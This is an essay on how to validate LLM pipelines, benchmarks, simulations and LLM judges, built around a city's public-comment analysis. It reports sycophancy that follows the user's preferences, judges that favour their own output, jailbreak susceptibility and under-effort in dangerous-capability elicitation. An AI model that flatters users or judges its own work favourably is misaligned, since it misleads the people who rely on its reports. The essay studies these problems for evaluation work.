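The figure is low because the pipeline found only five of the 20 legal objections that the coder found. A program that labelled every comment "no objection" would have higher raw agreement than the pipeline, at 90 percent, but a kappa of zero.

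Kappa can also understate agreement, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60 percent of the cases. Two experts may both answer "no" most of the time because "no" is usually correct, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa does not reflect that expertise. A low kappa on a lopsided task is therefore a reason to look at the counts, and the city's lawyers would learn more from "it missed 15 of 20" than from a kappa of 0.17. The correction for chance hardly matters for the main task, where forty statements are in roughly equal use. Chance agreement there is about 2.5 percent, so 85 percent raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.85.

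### When the coders disagree

Human coders make mistakes too, which limits how well any pipeline can score against them. Suppose each of three coders is right 80 percent of the time on a question with two possible labels, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of the comments (both right on 64 percent, both wrong on 4). The majority of the three is right on 89.6 percent, so a flawless pipeline would match the majority only that often and would probably miss a pass mark of 90 percent.

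The same arithmetic can make a mediocre pipeline look good. A pipeline that is right 80 percent of the time, like a single coder, agrees with the majority on 74 percent of the comments. That looks better than the 68 percent agreement between coders, but the fair comparison is with a fourth coder of the same skill, who would also agree with the majority 74 percent of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar effect for LLMs that rate code summaries and descriptions of code changes. Where human raters disagree, comparing an LLM with their pooled label often makes the LLM appear to match or surpass them. The paper therefore compares each LLM's score with a matched human baseline, separately for items with more and less consensus.

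Coders can disagree without either being wrong. One might match the comment about the mother's carer to a statement about residents' parking, and the other to one about access for disabled people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that such items may have no single correct label. In its experiments, the usual practice of collapsing several ratings into one label could select an LLM rater that performed up to 34 percent worse than the one chosen by an alternative method.

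Under the city's present rule, no pipeline can get credit for a comment on which all three coders differ, so if 40 of the 500 comments are like that, no pipeline can score above 92 percent. The city could let its coders mark every statement that fits a comment and count any of them as a match. It should at least report agreement separately for the comments on which the coders were unanimous.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

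Agreement with the coders might still be the wrong thing to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. If the city presents its totals as "what residents think", even perfect agreement with the coders won't give them construct validity, because people who write to the council about a bus lane are not a random sample of residents. The totals may still be a valid measure of what the comments say.

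In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine which claims a high score on GPQA supports. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score 65 percent. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three fields. To support a claim about specialized science in general, they want tests with more fields and open-ended questions. They find largely no support for the claim that the model can reason at a graduate level in general.

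Gaps of this kind are common in published LLM benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The team tested GPT-4o mini against human labels on 50 articles, then used it to screen out off-topic papers. Next, 29 experts read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445. For each one, they recorded what the benchmark claimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the paper's conclusions.

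Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data was the only source of items for 12.3 percent and a partial source for another 27.0 percent. Using such data can subtly distort results. The AIME mathematics exam, for example, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles awkward numbers. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

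These percentages are approximate. Two experts coded the same 46 papers, and their average kappa, calculated by treating all answers as equally likely by chance, was 0.524, well short of full agreement. The main faults are still frequent enough that different coders would probably have found them too.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers. Developers should define the phenomenon they want to measure and measure its parts separately, keep unrelated demands such as strict output formats from affecting the score, and sample tasks that represent the phenomenon's whole range. They should report the limits of any reused data, check whether models saw the test items in training, and use statistics to compare models. They should also study the models' errors and argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what they say it measures.

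The reviewers apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that it is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that its creators should have explained how far it also measures logical reasoning. Solving a problem takes reading comprehension, arithmetic and reasoning, so one can't tell from a wrong answer which of them failed. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals.

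### Simulated people and "believability"

Construct validity is hardest to establish when an LLM plays a person. Researchers have built simulated towns, markets and social networks in which LLM agents talk, trade and spread rumours, hoping to learn how real groups behave. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) examined how researchers had validated such simulations.

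They searched Scopus on 27 March 2025, found 209 papers, and followed up references. (Their preprint from that April, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), reports a different query that returned 35 papers.) They kept papers in which several LLM agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour, and excluded those about completing tasks. This left 35 papers. One person then classified the validation methods in each paper as main or supporting techniques.

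| Validation technique | Main | Supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by experts, crowd-workers or LLMs | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Subjective comparison with other models | 1 | 3 |
| Statistical comparison with other models | 1 | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The counts for the main techniques add up to more than 35 because some papers used several. Fifteen of the 35 papers relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their primary method. Evaluators often judged whether the simulation seemed believable. In a well-known example from 2023, Park and colleagues built a small town of 25 agents, interviewed them about their memories and plans, and had crowd-workers score how believable the answers were.

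Larooij and Törnberg judge such evidence by Sargent's standard of operational validity, which requires sufficient accuracy for the intended purpose. They ask for a test aimed at the mechanism or outcome under study, evidence from real human behaviour, and results that hold over several runs. Tests of believability often fail the first requirement. For example, researchers may simulate a social network to test how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share. Realistic posts provide little evidence about this effect, because it depends on when agents share a post and how they react to each other. Even an objective comparison, such as the cosine similarity between simulated and real posts, can fail the requirement for the same reason.

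Believability is also easy to achieve. Untrained readers are poor at telling LLM text from human text, particularly when they see one text at a time, although statistical comparisons show that the LLM's conversations are longer, more polite and more articulate. More recent models are even harder to tell from people. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, cite an experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of three-way conversations, and argue that such success doesn't establish an LLM's construct validity as a model of how people decide.

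Resemblance to a known social pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because LLMs are trained on text that includes social science research. Agents that form echo chambers, for example, may be reproducing published findings instead of generating the pattern through their interactions.

Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 per run with the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025, so the 1,000 runs of a modest sensitivity test would cost $5,000. With a more capable model at $100 per run, the same test would cost $100,000 (the paper says half a million, which appears to be an error).

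The studies are easy to classify, so relying on a single coder weakens the counts only slightly. It matters more for the conclusion that even studies with objective data "rarely achieve operational validity", because that conclusion depends on one team's reading of what each simulation was for, and the review gives no study-by-study verdicts.

### The case for simulations

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue against the general scepticism behind this review, though they do not respond to the review directly. They identify five problems: too little variety in the answers, bias in portraying particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like results from non-human mechanisms, and poor generalization to new situations. They consider all five tractable and suggest remedies such as prompts with rich personal detail and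 fine-tuning on social science data.

Their evidence comes from comparisons with real people. In the largest, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative US samples. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople. Anthis and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the variation explained, but those shares are the squares of the correlations, about 83 and 71 percent. GPT-4 did about as well as experts in the studies that had expert forecasts. Anthis and colleagues add that nobody reported how it did on the results that people found hard to predict, which would matter most for discovery.

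Another study built simulations of 1,052 people from long interviews with them. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This is a sensible reference standard because it accounts for human inconsistency. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers after two weeks, a simulation that gets 68 percent right scores 85 percent.

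Neither study meets Larooij and Törnberg's criteria, because the simulated people don't interact. Their review explicitly excludes the interview-based framework. Both papers can therefore be right. LLMs may predict individual answers well while simulations of whole societies remain unvalidated. The main open question is whether accuracy about individuals carries over to groups.

A validation that compares only averages may pass a simulation whose agents are too alike to behave as a real group would. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 recent studies and found that most compared their agents with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found less variation. Variation can change what a group does. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model of riots, each person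 joins once a certain number of others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone joins. If all 100 have a threshold of 49.5, nobody joins, even though the average threshold is the same.

Researchers agree more about what to do in the meantime. Anthis and colleagues support using simulations now for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm, and Larooij and Törnberg also see early theorizing as perhaps their best use. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploration if the patterns persist across random seeds, reworded prompts and different models, but hold that precise forecasts from unconstrained LLMs have no methodological support. Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful about full studies without human participants. They want researchers to publish their simulations'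 predictions, alongside those of human experts, before collecting the human data. This would fix the reference standard in advance and ensure that the LLM had not already read the results.

### An LLM as the judge

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly have an LLM rate the output instead. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used LLM judges, and 3.1 percent used only LLM judges.

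A judge that shares the system's faults makes the validation circular. Suppose a resident writes "Oh great, another bus lane", and the LLM restates this as "The city should build more bus lanes." If the city asks the same LLM whether the restatement is faithful, the LLM will probably miss the sarcasm again and approve. A different LLM helps only to the extent that it misreads different comments. Larooij and Törnberg found several simulations in which GPT-4 or ChatGPT rated the realism of LLM agents, and they cite evidence that LLMs favour their own output.

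Validation is less circular when people supply the reference and the LLM only compares the system's output with it. One of the 35 simulation studies used an LLM this way, to compare generated critiques with known responses. The city could have people restate the 500 comments by hand, then ask an LLM whether each of the pipeline's restatements means the same as the human one. The LLM could still get some comparisons wrong, but it would no longer decide what the resident meant.

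Checking an LLM judge against people shows how often it is wrong and in which direction. Broadwater and Broadwater used an LLM judge to label answers as unsafe, and one of them scored 200 answers without seeing its labels. The human and the judge agreed on 80.0 percent, with a kappa of 0.598. The other figures they report imply that the human found 96 unsafe answers, of which the judge caught 73 and missed 23, and that the judge wrongly flagged 17 others. Its total of 90 unsafe answers is close enough to 96 for a rough overall rate. But it missed almost a quarter of the unsafe answers, so it would be a poor way to find them all. Because there was only one human rater, we can't tell how many of the 40 disagreements were the judge's errors.

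A second human rater helps when validating an LLM judge. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how LLMs refine scientific hypotheses, gave two people the same prompt as the judge, and each worked without seeing the other's labels or the judge's. The researchers then calculated agreement between the two people, between each person and the judge, and between the judge and a consensus label. The consensus label counted an error only if both people had flagged it. This rule is deliberately conservative, so it treats the judge as wrong whenever the judge flags a real error that only one person noticed.

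Checking an LLM judge against human raters also adds little if the raters are poor. Some researchers defend LLM judges on the grounds that they agree with human raters, but Larooij and Törnberg take that agreement as a warning about untrained human judgement. For the comment pipeline, this is a reason to choose coders who know the street and the planning rules over crowd-workers who know neither.

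## What a failed or passed validation proves

The city runs its pipeline on the 500 coded comments and gets 60 percent agreement, far below the 85 percent it asked for. One planner concludes that restating comments and comparing embeddings is the wrong approach. Another thinks the prompt is bad and wants to try a new one. The result fits both views, because the approach alone doesn't imply any particular level of agreement.

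### Why a failure doesn't identify its cause

The argument behind the first planner's conclusion has two premises:

1. If the approach is sound, the LLM can restate comments accurately, the prompt asks for the right thing, the run settings are suitable, the embedding model places similar positions close together, and the coders' matches are correct, then agreement will reach 85 percent.
2. Agreement did not reach 85 percent.

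It follows that at least one of the six conditions in the first premise is false. With *H* for the soundness of the approach, *A*₁ to *A*₅ for the other conditions and *P* for the predicted result, the argument is:

(*H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*₅) implies *P*; not *P*; therefore not *H*, or not *A*₁, or … or not *A*₅.

The other five conditions are auxiliary assumptions, which must also be true for the test to be evidence about the approach. To attribute a failure to the approach, the planner would need independent evidence that all five are true.

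The physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics experiments in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to scientific knowledge as a whole. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) applied it to computer models of groundwater and other natural systems. In the paper's everyday example, an author promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the author is out. The promise looks false until one learns that the author's mother has died, and that the promise was honest but left out an assumption.

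When a model fails to reproduce the data, the fault may lie in the data rather than the model. Oreskes and colleagues write that the model must be faulty in some way, but this is too strong, since they themselves describe the data as full of inferences. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, cites a case in which modellers re-analysed a model for two months before they discovered that the model was not at fault and they had misinterpreted the data.

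A team can narrow down the cause by testing the assumptions separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. It measures how often a model succeeds at a task with no help, with correct answers to its subtasks, and with wrong answers to them. The city could have people restate the 500 comments by hand and send the results to the embedding step. If agreement rose from 60 to 87 percent, the LLM's restatements would be the main problem. If it stayed near 60, the planners should check the embedding model, the list of statements or the coders' matches. They could also replace each comment's restatement with that of a different comment, which should reduce agreement to about chance. If agreement didn't fall that far, something would be wrong with the scoring.

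The pattern of errors also helps identify why a validation failed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for consistent weakness across groups of similar items, because a single failure could come from random variation, ambiguous wording or a parsing error. If the pipeline agreed with the coders on 80 percent of comments with one position and 20 percent of those with two, and a third of the comments had two, overall agreement would be 60 percent. The likely cause of the low agreement would be the design's assumption that each comment has only one position.

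### What a pass leaves open

Now suppose agreement is 88 percent. Concluding that all six conditions hold would be a fallacy (affirming the consequent), because other combinations could produce the same figure. Oreskes and colleagues point out that two errors can cancel each other without anyone noticing. For example, the LLM might turn 30 neutral comments into support for parking, while the embedding step assigns 30 comments that do support parking to loading bays. The parking total would be right, but it would be wrong at the next consultation if only one of the errors recurred.

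"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. It defines verification as proof that a model is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is known to be correct. A groundwater model depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may not hold at a new site. The paper also rejects the common use of "validated" to mean that a model accurately represents the real system. It cites a review of five studies that compared earlier groundwater predictions with what happened, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. It prefers the term "confirmation", which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. It expects the same limits to apply to many artificial intelligence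 models.

Rykiel replies that validation doesn't require a model to be true, only accurate enough for its intended use, which is Sargent's standard. A model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens may assume that the volcano stays quiet. An eruption would make the model inapplicable, but it would still be valid for quiet conditions. In the same way, a model that fails a test in a new setting keeps its validation for the old one. Rykiel calls finding the limits of where a model applies "qualification". He also doubts that new vocabulary would help, since "confirm" and "validate" are synonyms in ordinary English.

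Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, write that many "validated" models have failed even in their intended use, some because conditions changed in ways the modellers hadn't anticipated. They suggest "model evaluation" as a better term than "validation".

Both sides accept that a pass doesn't prove a model true. They disagree about how much reassurance it gives, and the answer depends on what the city does next. If the 500 coded comments are a random sample of the 5,000 and the configuration stays fixed, a pass supports a sound statistical estimate for the other 4,500. Rykiel's sense of validation fits this case well. Next year's consultation will bring different comments and perhaps an LLM that the vendor has updated, so Bokulich and Oreskes's warning matters much more there.

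### Claims about some configurations and claims about all

What a single result can prove also depends on the form of the claim.

| Claim | After one genuine pass | After one genuine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Some configuration works | Proved | Still open |
| Every configuration works | Still open | Refuted |
| No configuration works | Refuted | Still open |

Engineers prove claims of the first kind by building something that works. Rykiel calls this "proof of concept" and notes that it can succeed even when nobody fully understands why the thing works.

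Safety claims are usually universal. If a company says that its chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent however a user asks, one successful request refutes the claim, but a thousand refusals don't prove it. Either result can also mislead, because, as Duhem argued, a test depends on background assumptions. A model may appear to pass because it saw the answers in training, or appear to fail a safety test because an LLM judge made a mistake.

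Developers who report that a model lacks a dangerous capability are making a claim of the third kind, "The model cannot do this." The strength of their evidence depends on elicitation, the effort they put into prompts, tools and settings to get the model to show what it can do. Failure on one plain prompt without tools is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve, because it tests only a single configuration. A developer that hopes for a low score also has little incentive to keep trying.

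In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this account, a failure counts against the capability only if the test got the model to attempt the task. A refusal or a misunderstood prompt doesn't settle whether the model has the capability. That the model was trying is then another auxiliary assumption.

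The word "reliably" rules out lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses this with two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget. Above the higher threshold, the model can solve the task reliably. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. The model solves tasks between the two thresholds only sometimes.

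How reliable a system must be depends on its purpose. The city couldn't use a pipeline that is right 0.5 percent of the time. But an attacker who can recognize a correct answer and makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one. A single success proves that the system can succeed, but estimating how often it does requires repeated trials.

### How far results should change a belief

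A failure that refutes nothing can still be evidence. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much. If an approach is sound, assume that 30 percent of configurations pass. If it is unsound, 2 percent pass anyway, through luck or errors that cancel. Before testing, the city considers the two possibilities equally likely. Bayes' rule gives its belief after a result:

P(sound | result) = P(result | sound) × 0.5 / [P(result | sound) × 0.5 + P(result | unsound) × 0.5]

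For one failure, this is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.98), or about 42 percent.

| What the city knows | Belief that the approach is sound |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
| One configuration failed | 42% |
| Ten independent configurations failed | 3% |
| The only configuration tried passed | 94% |
| At least one of ten independent configurations passed | 84% |
| Exactly one of ten independent configurations passed | 42% |

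One failure is only weak evidence against an approach, because most configurations fail even when the approach is sound. A pass is much stronger evidence, provided the city knows how many attempts came before it. A vendor that reports only its successful configuration may have tried ten, and an unsound approach has an 18 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Exactly one pass in ten tries should leave the city slightly more doubtful of the approach than it was before testing, because a sound approach would usually have produced more passes.

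These calculations require independent tests, and ten prompts on one model are not independent. If the model can't recognize sarcasm, rewording the prompt may not help. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how strongly one model's errors can repeat. It tested LLMs on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces along a line. The models made almost no errors on most moves. But on the larger puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each had a few moves that they got wrong more than half the time. A majority vote over repeated answers didn't help, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Different models had trouble with largely different moves.

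The results show that many tries on one model can provide less information than the number of tries suggests. The researchers repeated the same prompt instead of rewording it, so they didn't test how much a better prompt would have helped.

In the invented example, suppose a sound approach works with only half of the available models, and 60 percent of prompts pass on those, so 30 percent of all configurations pass. If ten prompts fail on a single model, the city's belief that the approach is sound falls only to 38 percent, because the city may have picked an unsuitable model. If one prompt fails on each of ten independently chosen models, its belief falls to 3 percent. Ten failed tests are much stronger evidence against the approach when they cover several models, because results can differ widely between models.

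### When trying again becomes an excuse

Failed validations can't strictly disprove the claim that some configuration works, because the city can always blame the prompt and try another configuration. But they can make the claim too improbable to act on, as ten independent failures do in the example above.

Scientists also defend theories against failed predictions by changing auxiliary assumptions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted this practice, but called a change progressive only if it leads to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct, and degenerating if it only accommodates known failures. When Uranus deviated from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also deviated, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity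 later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

The city can judge its own rescues in the same way. Suppose the second planner blames the instruction to state a single position. This explanation predicts that the errors will be mostly in comments with two positions, that a prompt allowing two will fix many of them while changing little else, and that the improvement will also appear in new comments. If all three happen, the planner has found a real fault. If the planner instead tries thirty wordings and keeps the only one that reaches 85 percent, the planner has no new prediction to test, and the success may be luck. Oreskes and colleagues use the term "forced empirical adequacy" for the result of a similar habit in groundwater modelling, where modellers adjust a model until it fits, then adjust it again when new data arrive.

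Some ways of saving a claim after a failed validation also make it less useful. Rykiel lists four options: adjust the model's parameters, change its structure, restrict its use or reject it. If the city restricts its pipeline to short English comments that take a single position, the pipeline may pass, but someone will have to read the other comments.

The city could avoid an endless search by making a narrower claim, for example that its team can find, within twenty attempts, a configuration that reaches 85 percent on new comments. Twenty failures would refute that claim, especially if the city had written it down before testing.

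### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Some readers took the failures it reported as proof that LLMs can't reason.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

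The models had to write out every move without using tools. The tests used 25 samples per puzzle size and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. This collapse began at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi and mostly at three pairs on River Crossing, a size that can be solved in 11 moves. Giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping didn't help. The paper suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

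That conclusion depends on auxiliary assumptions, including that every puzzle has a solution, that the answer fits within the token limit, and that writing out hundreds of correct moves is a fair test of reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, showed that the first assumption was false for some puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study scored models as failing those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues limited their revised analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models' accuracy had already collapsed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

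Lawsen's second criticism, that the models ran out of tokens on the Tower of Hanoi, is weaker. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen therefore argued that the models had chosen to stop early, and cited an output in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. This doesn't explain the errors Apple reports in its revised paper. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A token limit is unlikely to cause a wrong move that early.

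Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, but there were too few trials for a firm estimate. This proves that the models could express the solution as a program. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise they could have memorized. It also doesn't show that they could carry out the steps themselves, which is where they had failed.

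*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) later tested some of the other assumptions directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the problem. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two. The models Apple tested had failed that version at three pairs, so the failure was specific to them. Gemini's hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty.

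Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested whether models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they had to keep track of the disks. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a program that recorded each move, reported the new position and blocked illegal moves. The models failed on smaller puzzles than before and often looped through the same moves. Each test ran only once, so the exact size at which the models began to fail is uncertain, but the result does not support the idea that record-keeping was the main obstacle.

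*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes planning from execution and argues that the models Apple tested failed at execution. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects an error, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 percent accuracy per move, it would solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) 73 percent of the time, but an eight-disk one (255 moves) only 8 percent of the time. Its ability would appear to collapse on the larger puzzle even though its accuracy per move was the same.

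To measure execution separately, one experiment gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them which numbers to add to a running total. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single response, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Both figures exceed the 255 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but adding numbers from a list is a different task.

A constant error rate can't fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. Sinha and colleagues also found that error rates rise during long tasks. Models that answer without reasoning first are more likely to make a mistake when the text they are working from contains their earlier mistakes.

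Other researchers built systems to make execution more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that divides the Tower of Hanoi into tiny steps and has repeated LLM calls vote on each. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé found that similar voting did much less for Checkers Jumping, because models consistently got certain moves wrong. They had the model look several moves ahead at those points and combined its predictions. With this help and a description of the winning strategy, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves. Apple had reported collapse at four pieces on each side, or 24 moves.

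These successes refute any claim that an LLM-based system cannot solve long puzzles of this kind, but not Apple's narrower finding that the reasoning models it tested failed at around eight disks when they had to write out the whole solution unaided. Whether that was a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Shojaee and colleagues count the reliable execution of logical steps as part of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues treat it as a separate ability, and more puzzle results can't settle that disagreement.

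## Dependence on the language model and its version

One LLM can have little trouble with a task that defeats others, as the River Crossing puzzles showed. A test of one LLM therefore shows only how that LLM behaves, and other LLMs and later versions of the same one have to be tested separately.

### What became of 50 published findings

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about LLMs and repeated the tests on 20 newer models. Eight developers released these models between July 2024 and September 2026. They included small and large models, and both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

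To compare such different findings, the researchers used a relative effect size, *e*, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has disappeared. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. If the effect is the share of invented citations, a model that invents 11 percent has an *e* of 11/55, or 0.2. For a preference, *e* is 0 when the model chooses both options equally often. Suppose a paper reported that LLM judges chose the longer of two answers 70 percent of the time, 20 points above an even split. A newer judge that does so 54 percent of the time is 4 points above, so its *e* is also 0.2.

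For each finding, Queen and Zou plotted the effect against the models' release dates, fitted a trend line and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. If that value was at most a fifth of the original effect, they classified the finding as expired.

| Verdict | Findings | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly failures of ability: miscounting letters, arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
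| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Questions that need two facts combined, instructions spread over several turns, some social biases, judges' preference for longer answers, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

One of the expired findings was an earlier paper's report that LLMs preferred abstracts written by AI. The trend line now shows the opposite.

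Whether a finding expires seems to depend more on the kind of finding than on its topic. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of the eleven about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Each count is only about one higher than expected at the overall rate of 44 percent. But within sycophancy, models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers under pressure, while their praise follows the user's preference more than before. A developer can test for the first fault by checking whether the answer stays correct, but praise has no correct answer to check against, which may be why the second fault has been harder to remove.

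If the comment pipeline's LLM omits the second position in a two-sided comment, a newer model may well include it. But if the city uses an LLM to judge the restatements, it should not expect a newer judge to be less biased toward its own writing, because that bias has grown.

### How much the percentages can bear

News of the study has tended to make findings look more short-lived than they are. Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings either no longer held or had much smaller effects. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary published the next day, says that most of the findings are no longer true "after a few months", which counts the weakened findings as expired. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Vladimir Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, says that effects lasted about 16 months on average,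 but also that some 60 percent were still visible two years after publication. The two figures are compatible if the average covers only the findings that expired. How long effects lasted varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described the problem, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

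The 50 findings are not a random sample of research on LLMs. Even if they were, the sample is so small that the true share of expired findings could be anywhere from about 30 to 58 percent. Widely cited findings probably fade faster than most, because a striking failure, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", attracts both citations and developers who want to fix it. Widely cited effects may also have been overestimates, since a study that happens to get a large result is more likely to become famous. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which can expose an overestimate if the original model is still available.

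The trend lines have two weaknesses. According to Gubailovsky, the tested findings go back to late 2022, but the oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024, so the expiry date of an effect that disappeared in 2023 has to be estimated by extending the line backwards. Each line also averages over models that may differ widely. Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Even if a fault has "expired", then, the city can't assume that its own LLM is free of it.

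Some of the improvement could also come from memory, since the later models may have seen the published tests in training. A model that has read many articles about the number of r's in "strawberry" can answer "three" without counting. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives such exposure to the tests as one reason for abandoning a programming benchmark that OpenAI had published in August 2024. The other reason was that some of its tests were faulty. Memory hardly explains the effects that grew, and it is a less convincing explanation for the citations, because a literature review has to name real works on its subject and no published answer key lists them.

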